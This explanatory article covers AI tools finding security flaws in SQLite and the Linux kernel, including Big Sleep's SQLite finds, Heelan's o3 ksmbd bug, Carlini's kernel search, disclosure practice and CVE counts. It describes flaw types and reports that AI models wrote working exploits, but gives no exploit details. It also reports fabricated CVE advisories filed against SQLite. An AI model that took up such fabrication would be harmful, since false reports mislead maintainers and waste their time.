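# AI models that find and fix security flaws in open-source software: the Linux kernel, SQLite, rsync and other cases

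## How does a security flaw in open-source software get found and fixed?

Open-source software is software whose source code (the text that programmers write) anyone may read, copy and change. Most phones, web servers and company networks depend on some of it, and a security flaw in a popular program can let an intruder read private data or take over a machine. Since late 2024, tools that run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, have found previously unknown flaws in several of the most widely used open-source programs, and they now write many of the repairs as well. It still takes a lot of work to confirm a suspected flaw, fix it and get the repair onto the affected machines, and much of that work falls to people who didn't ask for the report.

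Three programs appear repeatedly in the published cases. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the hardware and enforces which users and programs may access what. The trade site LinuxSecurity lists Android phones, internet servers, research supercomputers and laptops among the machines that run it. SQLite is a small database that programmers build into other programs. Its developers estimate, in SQLite's *Most Widely Deployed and Used Database Engine*, that billions of copies exist and that smartphones alone probably hold over a trillion SQLite databases. The third program, rsync, copies files between machines and keeps the copies in sync, so it is often used for backups. A flaw in shared code like this is present everywhere the code runs, and the repair has to reach each copy separately.

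Maintainers look after such a program, reading proposed changes and deciding which ones to accept. Companies pay some of them, and others work in their spare time. The kernel has many maintainers, each responsible for one area, and a small security team that helps to check reports and pass them to the right maintainer. Members of that team act as individuals and are not allowed to tell even their employers about a flaw until it is resolved, according to LinuxBot's news item *Kroah-Hartman*, which summarises an account by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman. A small project may have a single maintainer who does all of this.

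### When a bug is a vulnerability

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to do something they should not be able to do. In a hypothetical example, the kernel's network file-sharing code copies each incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. A message that is too long overwrites whatever is next to the block. This is a vulnerability if any stranger on the network can send such a message. If only the machine's administrator can send one, it is an ordinary bug, because the administrator gains no new power by doing so.

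Each project decides for itself which bugs count as vulnerabilities. The kernel's developers explain their rules in *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation. Willy Tarreau wrote it, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merged it (accepted it into the official code) on 15 May 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026). A bug counts as a vulnerability when it breaks one of the kernel's basic guarantees, for instance that one ordinary user cannot read another's private files. A flaw that helps only an attacker who has already broken some other protection counts only as a "weakness". A crash that needs a maliciously built disk image is a regular bug, because the administrator is responsible for attaching disks and for what is on them. Bugs that need a fake USB device are also regular bugs. Developers still want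 to hear about all of these, but they handle them publicly, alongside other bugs.

According to *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, most reports sent to the kernel's security team describe ordinary bugs that the sender mistook for security bugs. Strictly, a false positive is a reported flaw that turns out not to be one. It is less clear whether a real bug mislabeled as a security bug should count, so a published error rate means little unless readers know whether it includes such cases.

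### From report to merged patch

A researcher who spots the unchecked message and wants the flaw fixed usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the project privately and publishing only once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate such cases, distinguishes the finder of a flaw, the reporter, the vendor (here, the project), the deployer who has to install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator between them. On CERT's account, the process ends only when deployers have put a patch or some other protection in place.

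The kernel's developers will not accept a report without four things: the exact versions affected, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it appears, and a reproducer, which is a small program or set of instructions that triggers the fault and confirms that it happened. The version matters because many reports concern bugs that someone has already fixed. The developers hold that if nobody can reproduce an issue, then by definition nobody can exploit it, so it is not a security bug. This rule is workable for developers who receive too many reports, but a real flaw that depends on rare timing can take a long time to reproduce.

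The next step is a patch, a proposed change to the source code. In the invented case, it might be two lines that reject any message longer than the block. The developers encourage reporters to send a tested patch, because even a wrong one helps them understand the bug. Maintainers check that the patch removes the cause rather than just hiding the symptom, and that it causes no regression, which is something that worked before the change and fails after it. For example, a limit set too low would block the attacker but also some honest users who send long messages. The kernel's developers prefer to discuss most bugs in public because a small closed group has fewer ways to test a fix and is more likely to overlook a legitimate use.

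Secrecy therefore has a drawback, and projects limit it in different ways. Once Linux kernel developers have a sound fix for an undisclosed flaw, they may delay publishing it for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that large operators can test and prepare. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other people's software, gives the vendor 90 days from the report to fix a flaw before the team discloses it, according to Willis (2025). If the vendor fixes it in time, users get a further 30 days to adopt the patch. Since July 2025 the team has also been trying out a notice, issued about a week after each report, that names the affected product without describing the flaw. Google's AI bug-finding project, Big Sleep, joined that trial.

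The kernel's developers have largely given up on keeping flaws found with AI secret. They instruct reporters to treat any such bug as already public because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find the same bug around the same time, often on the same day. The reporter posts the description openly and withholds only the reproducer, which maintainers can request privately.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

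A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2025-37899 so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Approved organisations, many of them makers of the software in question, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). They should give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently, whether or not a fix exists.

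The Linux kernel handles CVE numbers differently. The kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that the kernel's own team assigns them automatically only after a fix has gone into a stable kernel, a released version that receives repairs but no new features. The team is deliberately overcautious and numbers every fix it identifies as a possible security matter, because almost any kernel bug might help an attacker and it is often unclear, when a bug is fixed, whether it would. The CVE totals can therefore include fixes for bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable. These totals have climbed in 2026, and TechSpot (2026) puts the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release at nearly 2,000, up from about 500 for several years before. Jan Schaumann, quoted by Alsawaf (2026) in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, concluded from one such batch that trying to rank individual kernel changes by urgency is no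 longer feasible. The kernel team advises taking all released fixes together.

People mostly rate a vulnerability's severity with a CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has long published these scores, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS does not measure risk. The NVD's scores reflect the flaw's built-in features. They leave out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether a given machine exposes the faulty part, so the unchecked-message flaw could score above 9 and still be harmless on a laptop with file sharing switched off. When a vendor publishes no details, NVD staff assume the worst and enter 10.0.

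Independent scores are also becoming scarcer. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the database, used to analyse every CVE. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff fell behind even though they processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has prioritised the entries most likely to have widespread impact. It lists the others without scheduling them for analysis. It also no longer routinely scores entries already scored by the organisation that assigned the CVE number.

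### From the project to the user's machine

Most people get the Linux kernel through a distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, which packages it with thousands of other programs and sends out updates. When a flaw is reported, Debian's security team first checks whether it affects the version Debian ships. If so, the team prepares and tests a fix, builds the package for each type of processor, uploads it and publishes an advisory.

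The team usually backports the fix, which means applying the few lines that repair the flaw to the older version its users already have. Moving everyone to the newest release would bring in other changes, any of which might break somebody's system. Because of backporting, a repaired Debian package can have a version number that looks vulnerable, which misleads scanning tools that check only the number.

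Distributions fix only some flaws. *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports figures for 2024 from a talk by the Debian developer Samuel Henrique. There were 40,274 new CVEs across all software that year. Debian fixed 2,046 and issued 255 security advisories for its stable release. Only 56 of the CVEs relevant to Debian, equal to about 0.14% of the year's total, appeared in the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Attackers may also have used flaws that are not on the list, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a CVE count as a count of dangers. Debian's team chooses what to fix by judging each flaw in the context of its own system rather than by CVSS score, and a fix for a minor flaw may wait up to two months for the next scheduled release.

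Distributions release fixes for serious flaws faster, often many at once. The kernel package that Debian (2026) prepared on 30 July 2026, with urgency "high", included a series of repairs from the kernel's stable releases, some with CVE numbers and some without. The machine's owner then has to install the update and, for a kernel, normally restart. Henrique considers machines left without updates for a long time a greater risk than undiscovered flaws. Many applications carry their own copy of SQLite, so the maker of each one has to adopt the repaired version and ship a new release.

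### How people looked for flaws before language models

The oldest method is human review, in which someone reads the code. A good reviewer knows what a function is for and may notice, for example, that nothing checks the length of a message. But the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, reviewers lose concentration, and a file that worked well enough ten years ago may not have been read carefully since.

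Static analysis uses a tool to examine source code without running it. The tool applies rules written in advance, such as "flag any copy into a fixed-size block of memory without a length check first", and can cover every file. It does badly when the check is in a distant part of the program, or when the flaw depends on what the code is meant to do. For example, a missing test of whether a user may delete a particular file breaks no general rule. Rules that flag code too readily give maintainers many false positives, while narrower rules miss flaws.

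Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. It produces hard evidence in the form of an input that crashes the program. A fuzzer that sends random messages might find the invented flaw within minutes, but it might not find it in months if the faulty code runs only after a valid login and two requests in the right order. Fuzzing also tends to miss mistakes that cause no crash, such as handing one user's file to another. Crashes can also be misleading. For example, Henrique said that fuzzing an application's internal functions directly can turn up memory errors that nobody could trigger from outside.

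### What a language model adds

A language model can read a function together with the code around it and work out what the function relies on, such as its caller having verified the length. The model can then check whether every caller does so. Nobody has to write a rule for this beforehand, and the search does not depend on happening to try the right input. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Heelan found a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server using only OpenAI's o3 model, which was given code and returned text, with no tools for running anything.

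A model that only reads code cannot check its answers, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. An agent, which is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, can check its answers by opening more files, writing a test, running the program and looking at the result. If the test crashes the program, the agent has a reproducer for the suspected flaw. If not, it can revise the idea or drop it. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) presents OpenAI's system for searching the kernel, which has separate stages for discovery, validation, assessment of exploitability and patch writing. The kernel's developers, who receive many AI-assisted reports, find that the tools can often produce a working reproducer, and that many are better at writing code than at evaluating it. They advise reporters to seriously doubt any finding if the tool cannot produce a reproducer for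 it.

### Why the stages need separate counts

Findings drop out at every step, and a published total can count those left after any of them. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also distinct abilities. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had its model Opus 4.6 try to write exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker can use a vulnerability) for flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. These are counts of successful attempts, not of distinct flaws in Firefox.

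A hypothetical example shows how much the totals can differ. An agent spends a week searching a file-compression library for flaws, and three months later the results are as follows.

| Stage | Number | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 600 | The agent marked a passage of code as possibly unsafe |
| Reproduced | 150 | A test triggered the fault |
| Shown to be exploitable | 20 | The agent built a working exploit |
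| Reported | 100 | Of the 150, 40 were duplicates and 10 had fixes already |
| Patched | 80 | Somebody wrote a repair |
| Merged | 60 | The maintainers accepted the repair |
| Installed | 25 | A distribution shipped these fixes, and half its users have updated |

A press release could accurately announce 600 potential flaws, 150 confirmed ones or 20 exploitable ones. The counts do not fall steadily from row to row, because the agent's operators also reported bugs for which they had no exploit. The search may yield close to 60 CVEs if the maintainers assign them to fixes as the kernel's team does, but at most 20 if they require a working exploit.

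The error rate depends just as much on the stage at which it is measured. If the maintainers reject 10 of the 100 reports because the code was working as intended, the false-positive rate is 10%. Measured from the agent's first suspicions, the rate appears to be 75%, because 450 of 600 failed to reproduce, although some of those 450 may be real flaws that the agent could not trigger. None of the flaws have been repaired for the half of the distribution's users who have not yet updated.

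## What did Google's Big Sleep find in SQLite?

Google has publicised two flaws that Big Sleep, its AI bug-finding project, helped find in SQLite, one in October 2024 and one in June 2025. SQLite was a demanding test because few developers check their own programs so thoroughly. Three people maintain SQLite. The library has about 155,800 lines of code and roughly 590 times as many lines of tests, according to Voss in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*.

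SQLite's oldest set of tests contains 51,445 distinct cases. A second, private set takes every branch in the core library's code both ways at least once. It also meets a stricter standard used for aircraft software, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The developers' own fuzzer also tries close to a billion altered inputs a day.

### How the agent searches

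Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024), researchers at Google's Project Zero, presented in June 2024. They wanted a language model to examine code as systematically as a human security researcher does, and hoped it would catch flaws that fuzzers cannot reach. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then joined the project, which was renamed Big Sleep. The run that found the first SQLite flaw used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could browse the source code and run the program in a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state.

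The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems still in the code. Google Project Zero (2024) describes this task as variant analysis, which means starting from a known bug or a recent change and looking for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers do this by hand, and the team had kept seeing them exploit variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Variant analysis is also easier for a model than an open-ended search, because there is a specific possible flaw to check for.

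Google's researchers chose SQLite partly because Team Atlanta, an entrant in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had found a less serious flaw in it earlier in 2024. They wanted to see whether they could find a more serious one.

### The flaw of October 2024

The agent found the first flaw indirectly, and being able to run the program mattered a good deal. It began with a rather vague theory about the change it had received, and its first test failed because that copy of SQLite lacked a component the test needed. The agent looked for a substitute, wrote a new test and crashed the program, though the bug was slightly different from the one it had been looking for. It explained the cause precisely only after the crash, in a summary that the team considered almost ready to send.

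The fault was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program writes to memory just before the start of a small block. SQLite stores the special value minus one in a field that otherwise holds a column's number, and one function did not handle that value, which caused the bad write. The tested copy contained an extra check that stopped the program when the error occurred. Ordinary copies lack the check, so the write would damage neighbouring data.

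Google's researchers called the flaw exploitable, but they published a crash and an analysis of what would probably follow, without a working exploit. They described one successful run and didn't say how many runs found nothing, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Google reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in early October, and they fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Google announced the find in November and said it believed this was the first public example of an AI agent discovering a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

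Even if the flaw had shipped, its reach would have been limited. Lyons reported in *The Register* that it was in SQLite's stand-alone command-line program, not in the library that phones and browsers carry. SQLite's developers claim complete test coverage only for the core library, which weakens Voss's argument that the find proves a flaw can survive complete coverage.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

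The crashing input was short and simple, so Google's researchers asked why years of fuzzing had not produced it. The main reasons were ordinary gaps in testing. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, tested a version of SQLite without the faulty extension. Another fuzzing set-up contained an older copy of the function that predated the mistake. A third could have reached the flaw, but hardly anyone seems to have used it.

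The team then ran a fuzzer called AFL on the program the agent had examined. They made sure its starting examples contained the necessary keywords, but it still had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core. Further hints did not help much. AFL normally keeps an altered input if it makes the program run new code, but here that did not lead it towards the crash. It seemed able to find the flaw quickly only when one of its examples was already very similar to the input that triggers the crash.

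This experiment is weak evidence that AI finds flaws better than fuzzing does. The team chose a flaw the agent had already found, so the agent could not lose the comparison, and six days of fuzzing on one core is far less than SQLite's developers routinely run. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, the language programs use to query databases, because most random changes to a query make it invalid, so SQLite rejects it immediately. Google's researchers acknowledged this in 2024, saying that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The experiment does support the narrower claim that the agent could find a flaw that a reasonable attempt at general-purpose fuzzing missed.

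### The flaw that attackers may have had

The second flaw, CVE-2025-6965, was in the core library and affected every version before 3.50.2, so it better illustrates Voss's point about coverage. When a query that calculates totals or similar summaries referred to an extremely large number of columns, SQLite stored a column's position in a space too small to hold it. The stored value was negative, and SQLite then read and wrote outside the proper block of memory.

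SQLite fixed the flaw quickly, but the published dates differ slightly. SQLite's *Recent News* (2026) dates version 3.50.2 to 28 June 2025. Coopersmith's *SQLite* (2025), a post to a security mailing list, passes on Google's later advisory, which dates the report to 28 June and the fix to 30 June.

On 15 July Google made a much larger claim. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the flaw had been "known only to threat actors" and that Google had predicted they would soon use it and stopped them before they could. Walker believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

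A Google spokesperson told The Record, for *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, had found traces suggesting that somebody was preparing to use a zero-day. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The group could not immediately tell what the flaw was, so it passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it.

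MITRE's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), gives the agent an even smaller role. It credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Human analysts supplied the warning and the clues, and the agent helped to trace them to a specific fault in a specific file. That is useful work, particularly against a deadline, but it is a different task from the unprompted discovery the headline might suggest.

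Outsiders cannot confirm that the flaw the agent isolated was the one the attackers held, because Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what traces they had left. An agent looking for one bug can find another, as the 2024 run showed. The public record on attacks is little help, since it would look the same whether Google prevented an attack or none was coming. The assessment preserved in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) listed exploitation as "none" on 15 July 2025. By April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had changed this to "poc", which means that a demonstration exists but the agency knows of no real attacks.

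"Foiled" is also accurate only if the intended victims updated in time, including any copies of SQLite inside other products. SQLite's developers publish their changes openly, so anyone could see from the repair where the weakness was. In October 2026, Siemens still listed older versions of two of its products as affected in the MITRE entry. There is solid evidence that Google found a real flaw and got it repaired within days, but the claim that this stopped an attack rests on Google's word.

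### Was it "critical"?

Walker called the flaw critical, but Google's CVSS score in the catalogue entry is 7.2, which is "high" and well below "critical". Google's advisory also rates it "High" and warns that it could let an attacker run their own code on a victim's machine.

Sources differ on how severe the flaw is. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.8 on version 3 of the CVSS scale, alongside Google's 7.2 on the newer version 4. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) gives 7.7 on version 3 and rates the fix as medium priority. SQLite's developers said the release containing the fix addressed "minor problems".

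Much of the disagreement is about how easily an attacker could reach the faulty code. SQLite's description of the flaw involves an attacker who can already run SQL of their choosing in an application. SQLite's developers say that every vulnerability ever reported in it requires either that ability or a malicious database file that the application opens, and that few real applications allow either. Google's score is also based on a difficult attack by someone who already has some access. Under those conditions, "high" is the fairer rating, though anyone running an application that accepts strangers' queries would have had good reason to update quickly.

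### Who wrote the fixes

SQLite's developers repaired the first flaw themselves. For the second, the MITRE entry links to a change in SQLite's own code repository. A copy kept by the Linux distribution AlmaLinux shows that the change is small, adding a limit on the number of columns and an error message for any query that exceeds it. In its accounts, Google does not credit Big Sleep with helping to write the change, and CodeMender, Google's agent for writing patches, came later.

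SQLite's developers could not have merged an AI-written patch directly, even a perfect one. The code is in the public domain, and they want to be able to trace each line to an author who has given up all rights to it. They therefore accept patches only from people who have submitted an affidavit giving up those rights, and they describe the project as open-source but "not open-contribution". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that SQLite refuses outside contributions, but its creator, D. Richard Hipp, objected that the developers are "just very selective" and require a lot of paperwork (Willison, 2025, *Copyright Release for Contributions To SQLite*).

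SQLite's *AGENTS.md*, a file of guidance for AI coding tools, states that the project "does not accept agentic code". In May 2026 the developers removed the word "currently" from this ban to strengthen it, according to Willison (2026). The project does accept bug reports from agents if they include a test case that reproduces the problem. An agent may also attach a patch to illustrate a possible fix, but SQLite's three maintainers then write their own version.

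### AI reports to SQLite in 2026

That work grew sharply in the spring of 2026. On 17 May, Hipp (2026) announced in *Forum split* a separate forum for machine-generated bug reports, including those from fuzzers, static analysers and AI agents. He wrote that the old forum was for human users. SQLite's *About This Forum* attributes the split to an "avalanche" of AI-generated reports, many of them poor or about cases that hardly ever arise.

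Many of the reports were correct, though. SQLite (2026), the release notes for version 3.53.4 of 24 July, describes the changes as fixes for problems "mostly coming from AIs". The fixes covered bugs of all kinds, and the notes do not identify which were security flaws or which tools found them, so they cannot be counted among Big Sleep's finds. According to Voss, the rush had subsided by August, and the developers found the remaining reports increasingly insignificant.

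Other reports described flaws that did not exist. On 29 July, Hipp (2026) warned in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that someone had obtained dozens of CVE numbers for SQLite and that none of those the developers had sampled was valid. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, tested six of them for the security company JFrog. Their severity scores ranged from 7.5 to 9.8. Some of the advisories referred to functions that were not in the named version of SQLite, and one cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. None of the supplied demonstrations caused a crash. Berger judged 54 of 55 advisories from the same account, which covered SQLite and other software, to be fabricated.

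Berger's evidence that an AI wrote them is weaker, since it relies partly on an automatic text detector, but the tests on the code do not depend on who the author was. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that assigned the numbers, did not contact SQLite's developers before publishing them, according to Hipp. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297* (2026) records that MITRE published one of the six on 27 July and withdrew it on 31 July. A forum member suggested that SQLite take over numbering its own flaws, as the Linux kernel's developers have done. Hipp looked at the procedure and declined, saying he already had "enough process" in his life.

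## How did AI findings in the Linux kernel grow from single bugs to hundreds?

The first widely discussed AI finding in the Linux kernel was a single bug, and a human specialist did much of the work. Sean Heelan, who published his account in May 2025, had been looking for flaws by hand in ksmbd, the kernel's server for sharing files over a network. He had already found several when OpenAI released o3, and he decided to use them to test the new model.

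### One new flaw in 200 runs

For the test, Heelan chose a use-after-free flaw in the code that checks who is logging in. In this type of flaw, a program keeps using memory after freeing it. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, which he estimated was the least a person would have to read to understand the flaw. He also told the model which type of flaw to look for, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Since a language model can answer the same request differently each time, he ran the request 100 times.

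o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Another 28 reports were false positives, so nearly four in five of its bug reports were wrong. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan saw o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but with counts this small the difference could be due to chance.

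Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code, enough to cover every command the server accepts, and ran it another 100 times. This time it found the known flaw only once. But the other reports included a use-after-free that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. This became CVE-2025-37899. Spotting it requires keeping track of several connections that share the same data, and Heelan believed this was the first public account of a language model finding a flaw of that kind. He did not say how many runs found it. He put the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50.

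A ratio like that is tolerable only for someone who can tell quickly which report is right. Heelan had picked the module, the type of flaw and the code to include, and he knew ksmbd well enough to recognise a real bug. Even so, he realised only on reading o3's report about the new flaw that the repair he had proposed for the login flaw was incomplete. When he reread the first set of reports, some repeated his mistake and others avoided it. He conceded that, with so many false reports, he might not have read them all closely enough to notice the ones that avoided it.

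Heelan said at the time that o3 had a reasonable chance of helping with a problem that fits into fewer than 10,000 lines of code, a small fraction of the kernel's roughly 40 million.

### Carlini's backlog

Within a year, that limit mattered much less. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the [un]prompted security conference in 2026 how he had searched the entire kernel with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running on the model Opus 4.6. According to the write-up *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, the agent needed very little supervision. Unlike Heelan, Carlini did not have to select a promising module or prepare the relevant code.

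In his talk, he concentrated on a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The flaw was in the kernel's server for NFS, another system for sharing files over a network, and an attacker could reach it from a different machine. To find it, the agent had to understand in detail how NFS clients and servers communicate. Carlini said he had never found a flaw of this kind before and now had "a bunch".

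The write-up dates the mistake to March 2003, but the change it quotes as the origin is dated 22 September 2003, so "23 years" is a slight exaggeration. The mistake had still survived more than two decades of human review, static analysis and fuzzing.

There is less public evidence for the other bugs. The write-up lists five kernel flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported by then. Besides the NFS overflow, they are an out-of-bounds memory read in io_uring (which speeds up reading and writing), a missing consistency check in futex (which programs use to coordinate their threads), and two bugs in ksmbd, a use-after-free and a mix-up between positive and negative numbers. Only the NFS fix has "heap overflow" in its title.

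Carlini had many more potential findings than these five. He told the audience that he had "several hundred crashes" the kernel's maintainers had not seen, because he lacked the time to validate them and would not send the maintainers "potential slop". A crash is not yet a confirmed vulnerability, and several crashes can have the same cause. The talk as reported does not give enough information to calculate an error rate. Heelan's difficulty was finding one flaw among wrong answers, whereas Carlini's was having more plausible findings than one person could check.

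Carlini also tried to repeat the work with the older models Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, then about eight and six months old, but they found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. This is a better comparison than one between Heelan's results and Carlini's, which differ in the tools and the amount of code as well as the model. Carlini expected "an enormous wave" of security bugs in the following months. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting 948 flaws from its own search of the kernel.

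### From 500 CVEs per release to more than 1,500

A new version of the kernel comes out every eight or nine weeks. On 28 August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, posted a chart of CVEs per release from his slides for a September talk. He wrote that "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs" in recent months.

He posted the chart as an image without giving the figures in the text, and news sites that read the values off it disagree. The Russian site linux.org.ru, in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), put the average for versions 6.9 to 6.19 at about 500, with more than 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* gives the same values. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000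 for 7.2. The safest estimates are 1,000 to 1,200 for 7.0 and 1,500 to 2,000 for 7.2. Some coverage also cited "more than 2,000", which was a projection for 7.3, the version that followed in October.

The chart counts the CVEs fixed in each release, so a flaw from 2003 that somebody repairs in 2026 counts towards the 2026 release. When someone asked Kroah-Hartman whether it counted CVEs fixed or CVEs found in newly added code, he answered "Fixed", linux.org.ru reported. The chart had confused some early viewers. One asked whether new releases were full of bugs, and another joked that 7.0 had more vulnerabilities than 6.0. A reply in an earlier copy of the gregkh thread suggested a clearer title, "CVEs fixed per release".

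Counted by calendar date, however, the rate of kernel CVEs fell slightly just as the AI findings arrived. OpenNET (2026) reported Kroah-Hartman's tally of 2,308 kernel CVEs for the first half of 2026, more than any other issuer, including Google with 1,752. That is about 89 a week, down from the 100 a week that Kroah-Hartman gave for 2025 in *Linux in the Land of LLMs*.

The two measures probably differ because the team can assign a CVE number long after the fix. At 500 per release, the new releases of 2025 would account for only about 60 CVEs a week, so the team was presumably also numbering fixes from older releases that year. In 2026 the team fell behind, and it published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July, according to a mailing-list post carried by Openwall (2026). The entries had been waiting in a public queue for weeks. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Kroah-Hartman, writing as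 Greg KH (2026), explained that the queue had built up over six weeks of conferences and holidays, and that he had worked through it when he found time at the weekend.

Counting by release is the better method because it ties each CVE to the version that contains the fix, no matter when the CVE was issued. The count for 7.2 may still be too low, because Kroah-Hartman posted the chart the month 7.2 came out and reviewers may have assigned CVEs to more of its fixes since.

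### What earns a kernel CVE

Kernel developers were issuing CVEs in very large numbers before AI tools became good at finding flaws. They took over the numbering in February 2024 and ranked third among all issuers that year and first in 2025, according to a summary by the news site LWN of Kroah-Hartman's account. A large total is therefore partly a result of the rules for assigning CVEs, and only a change in the total can be evidence of AI's effect.

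The Linux kernel's CVE team does not give a number to every fix, although the overcautious policy in the kernel documentation is easily read that way. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) describes how the team chose. Lee Jones was one of its three members, along with Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin. At first, all three read every patch that went into the stable kernel, looking for overflows, crashes, lock-ups, data leaks and similar faults, and voted on it. A patch with three votes got a CVE, and one with two was reviewed again and discussed. Jones gave the repair of a broken LED driver as an example of a fix that nobody would sensibly consider for a CVE.

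The team assigns CVE numbers liberally, but not to every change. Between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, it assigned 863 numbers for 16,514 changes, or about 5%. It had also withdrawn 65 numbers after outsiders, notably engineers at the Linux company SUSE, pointed out duplicates and entries that did not deserve a CVE.

It is liberal because it does not try to judge how serious each flaw is, since people set up the kernel in so many different ways. Jones argued that a flaw nobody can reach on one machine may be trivial to exploit on another, and that an attacker can combine a minor flaw with others. But the owner of a particular machine learns little from a kernel CVE. For those who will not install every update, Kroah-Hartman recommends an automatic check that compares the files each CVE affects with the files that went into their own kernel. On a "normal" system, he wrote, this leaves about 10%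 of the CVEs. For 7.2 that would be 150 to 200, which is still a lot to review by hand every nine weeks.

### Old flaws and obscure drivers

Kroah-Hartman sees the rise as good news. He told Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, that developers were "fixing lots of old debt" and were not adding more buggy code. He based this on figures for which release introduced each flaw. The release that introduced the most CVEs is 5.15, from 2021, well before the current wave.

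The origin figures support him, but they can't settle the matter. As he noted, the kernel's developers only began tracking CVEs properly in 2024, which makes older data hard to compare. People have also had five years to find flaws in code from 2021 but only months for code from 2026, so some of the recent code may look clean simply because nobody has examined it for long. A count of repairs can't show how many flaws each new version of Linux introduces, but the chart does rule out the alarming interpretation that each one arrives with three or four times as many as before.

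Press reports generally describe most of the newly fixed flaws as minor. The technology site Phoronix, quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), described them as most often lower-priority vulnerabilities, many in old or obscure drivers (a driver is the code that operates one kind of device). TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) applied this description to "the vast majority" of them. Neither gave a count, and the kernel's team does not rate severity, so no official tally exists to check these claims against.

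Many of the flaws are plausibly in neglected code. An agent will review a driver for hardware that hardly anyone owns, whereas human reviewers mostly ignored such files. Flaws in this code never mattered to most users, and maintainers have responded by deleting some of it. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) lists a driver for a 40-year-old graphics card and the AppleTalk networking protocol among the removals in Linux 7.2. Linux.org.ru reported that developers dropped support for a 1990s Unix disk format for 7.3, and that its maintainer thought the code by then served as little more than a target for automated bug-finders.

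But some of the findings are in code that is still in use. In the abstract for the July 2026 talk *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that the networking code was "taking the brunt" of the reports produced with language models. Networking includes many obsolete drivers, but also code that runs on nearly every connected machine. The flaws that Heelan and Carlini found were in file-sharing servers that people still use.

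### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The timing of the jump in CVEs fits Kroah-Hartman's account of when AI-generated security reports improved. In late March 2026, he said that until recently most had been "slop", obviously wrong or of low quality. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he told The Register (*Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*). Around the time of that change, developers were working on version 7.0, the first for which the CVE count jumped.

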